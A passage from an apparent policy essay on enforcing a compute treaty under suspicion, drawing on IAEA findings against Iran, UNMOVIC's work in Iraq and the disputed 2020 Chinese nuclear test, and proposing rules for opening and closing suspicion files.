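A guilty state may still prefer to refuse inspection. If State B expected sanctions for an illegal model but only a reprimand for locking the gate, it would lock the gate. The penalty for refusing should therefore grow with time and end when inspectors get in. Under the draft, moving AI chips and conducting medium-sized training runs both need the treaty body's approval. The body could withhold approvals from State B until it let inspectors in, a penalty that, unlike bombing, is easy to reverse.

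Getting inspectors in can itself require pressure. Iraq refused UNMOVIC's inspectors for nearly three years and accepted them in September 2002 only after appeals from Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. The inspectors then gradually gathered evidence. Pressure for that kind of access is about as much as suspicion can reasonably justify.

### When an agency is "not able to verify"

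Nuclear safeguards include a rule that comes close to allowing enforcement on suspicion. Under Article 19 of Iran's inspection agreement with the IAEA, the agency's board may report Iran to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The board does not have to find that any material has, but it must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The board used the same rule against North Korea in 1993.

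The IAEA Board of Governors used the rule against Iran on 12 June 2025. The case concerned uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. According to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, the inquiry began in 2018. The board had already demanded Iran's cooperation in five resolutions since 2020.

In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material were non-compliance with its inspection agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Its reasons included Iran's failure to give technically credible explanations for the particles, the cleaning of suspected locations, and the removal of items from a site at Turquzabad in 2018. Nobody had told the agency where those items went, and it could not determine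 whether the uranium had been used up, mixed with declared stock or hidden.

Nineteen of the board's 35 members voted for the resolution, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote (Saudi Gazette). Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment site. It maintained that it had declared everything its agreement required, and had earlier suggested that saboteurs might have planted the particles.

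The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in later that month. The timing does not show that the finding caused the attack, and the resolution called for a diplomatic solution. In September 2025 European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran through a procedure attached to the 2015 nuclear deal. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after another board resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume. War broke out again in 2026.

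In June 2026 the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to order Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it (ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026)). In September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the breach it had found 15 months earlier (The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran again objected that the resolution was political. Its envoy blamed the air strikes for the lack of safe access to the sites (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

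The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left inspectors knowing less. According to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), much of the enriched uranium, including some close to weapons grade, probably survived, and Iran had not let the IAEA back in to check. A government that bombs a suspected data centre should expect a similar result. Some chips might survive, and the accused state would have an excuse to keep inspectors away from them.

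The IAEA board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance rests on a breach of Iran's duty to cooperate rather than on suspicion. Iran had accepted that duty, inspectors had physical evidence that raised specific questions, and Iran had several years to answer them. The finding that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion is closer to suspicion. But its direct effect is small, because it allows the board to refer the matter to the Security Council, which decides for itself what to do. The board has no power to authorise force.

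Iran's case also shows how the two can merge. Any government can open a site, but it may be unable to explain a particle of uranium if the people responsible are dead or the records are lost. If a state breaches its duty whenever its explanation fails to convince, it is in the same position as Iraq. The resolution on Iran partly avoids this problem by also citing conduct that Iran could control, such as the cleaning of sites. Under a compute treaty, a state should be found non-compliant only for acts within its power. State B breaks its duty if it withholds invoices or lies about them, but not if it can't produce them because the buyer has gone bankrupt and shredded its copies.

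A similar rule for compute would also need narrow limits. No agency could verify that a large country has no secret data centre, so a general power to act when it is "not able to verify" would always apply to every state. The rule should cover only a named building, a shipment or a period at a declared site. It should allow the treaty body to tighten monitoring or withhold approvals, but not to recommend sanctions or force.

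### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020

No treaty body had the power to resolve the suspicion raised on 6 February 2026, when a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the nuclear test-ban treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, as President Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would.

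The test-ban organisation's monitoring network provided little evidence. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, after American officials had given the exact minute, CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. Floyd said that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

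NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found a signal that could fit an explosion but warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. American officials placed the event at China's Lop Nur test site, according to Brumfiel's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The network's coordinates were more than 100 km outside the site's northern edge, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, although locations for such weak signals are uncertain.

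Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but noted that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace.

Because of decoupling, the network's failure to identify a test is weak evidence that none took place. In salt, decoupling has reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of up to 70, and Liang cites an estimate of 20 to 40 for rock. A 300-tonne explosion could therefore look like about 4 tonnes in salt, or 8 to 15 tonnes in rock. The network would probably have identified nothing whether or not such a test happened, so the lack of an identification has a likelihood ratio close to 1. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) nevertheless reported that its ambassador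 had cited Floyd's first statement to refute the charge. The American case is also weak, because a faint tremor is consistent with either a hidden test or an ordinary small earthquake. The United States may have better intelligence that it has not released, but outsiders cannot assess it.

The test-ban treaty provides for inspections that could examine such a case, but only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The public accusation also came more than five years after the alleged test, and most of the radioactive gases that inspectors would look for decay within months. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, also says the delay and the lack of an inspection make the dispute harder to settle.

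According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), American officials said in September that they were quietly discussing the alleged test with China, and now put the explosion at 10 tons. CNN reported that the talks covered visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing reciprocal visits. In October the US official responsible for arms control repeated the charge at the United Nations in a presentation that diplomats called "confrontational".

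The United States is also trying to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, and on 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Such experiments can show what seismic signal a hidden test would produce, but not what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

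Better measurements, private talks and mutual visits are sensible responses to a suspicion like this. If the United States resumed nuclear testing because of it, other countries would probably follow, and the moratorium would not return even if the tremor turned out to be an earthquake. A compute treaty could fail in the same way if one side secretly resumed training because it suspected the other had done so.

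### Closing or renewing a file

An unresolved suspicion can do harm for years, as companies in the accused country lose customers and its rivals revive the charge whenever it suits them. But dropping a suspicion too early would reward a state for waiting. In March 2003 UNMOVIC sorted about 100 open issues with Iraq into 29 groups and suggested how Iraq could resolve each group. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) says the duty to define these tasks precisely was probably meant to protect Iraq against "moving of the goalposts". UNMOVIC admitted that it could not always list every acceptable answer, and that some questions might never have one. In those cases, continued monitoring could provide some of the missing confidence.

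The IAEA's resolution on Iran similarly lists the explanations, information and access that would let the agency report the issues as no longer outstanding. A compute treaty could build on both examples with the following rules, which are a proposal:

1. When the treaty body opens a file, it writes down the specific questions, the period and place they concern, and the evidence that would answer each one. It may add a question later only if new evidence raises it.
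2. The file expires after a fixed time, such as 90 days. The treaty body can renew it only if it has received new evidence from an independent source or the state has failed to perform a duty.
3. If the evidence disproves the suspicion, the treaty body says so publicly, provided that the accusation was public. This gives the accused state and its companies something to show their customers.
4. If the state has done everything in its power and a question remains, the treaty body closes the file as "unproved". It may keep some extra monitoring for a stated period in place of an answer.
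5. If the state has refused to do something in its power, the treaty body opens a separate case about the refusal. That case ends when the state complies, even if the original suspicion remains.
6. Every restriction based on the suspicion ends with the file. The evidence stays in storage, so that investigators can reopen the case if a witness or a missing serial number turns up.

Under these rules, much depends on how State B responds after inspectors find the empty hall. The treaty body would ask for the tenant's name, the lease, electricity readings for March and the resale invoices, and would send the missing chips' serial numbers to manufacturers and repair shops. If State B handed over everything it had, and the tenant turned out to be a bankrupt company whose directors had left the country, the treaty body would close the file as unproved, perhaps with a year of extra visits to large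 buildings that State B had not declared. If State B refused to name the tenant, the treaty body could find it in breach of its duty to answer and stop approving its chip transfers until it named the tenant, but would still have no grounds to find that State B had trained a banned model.
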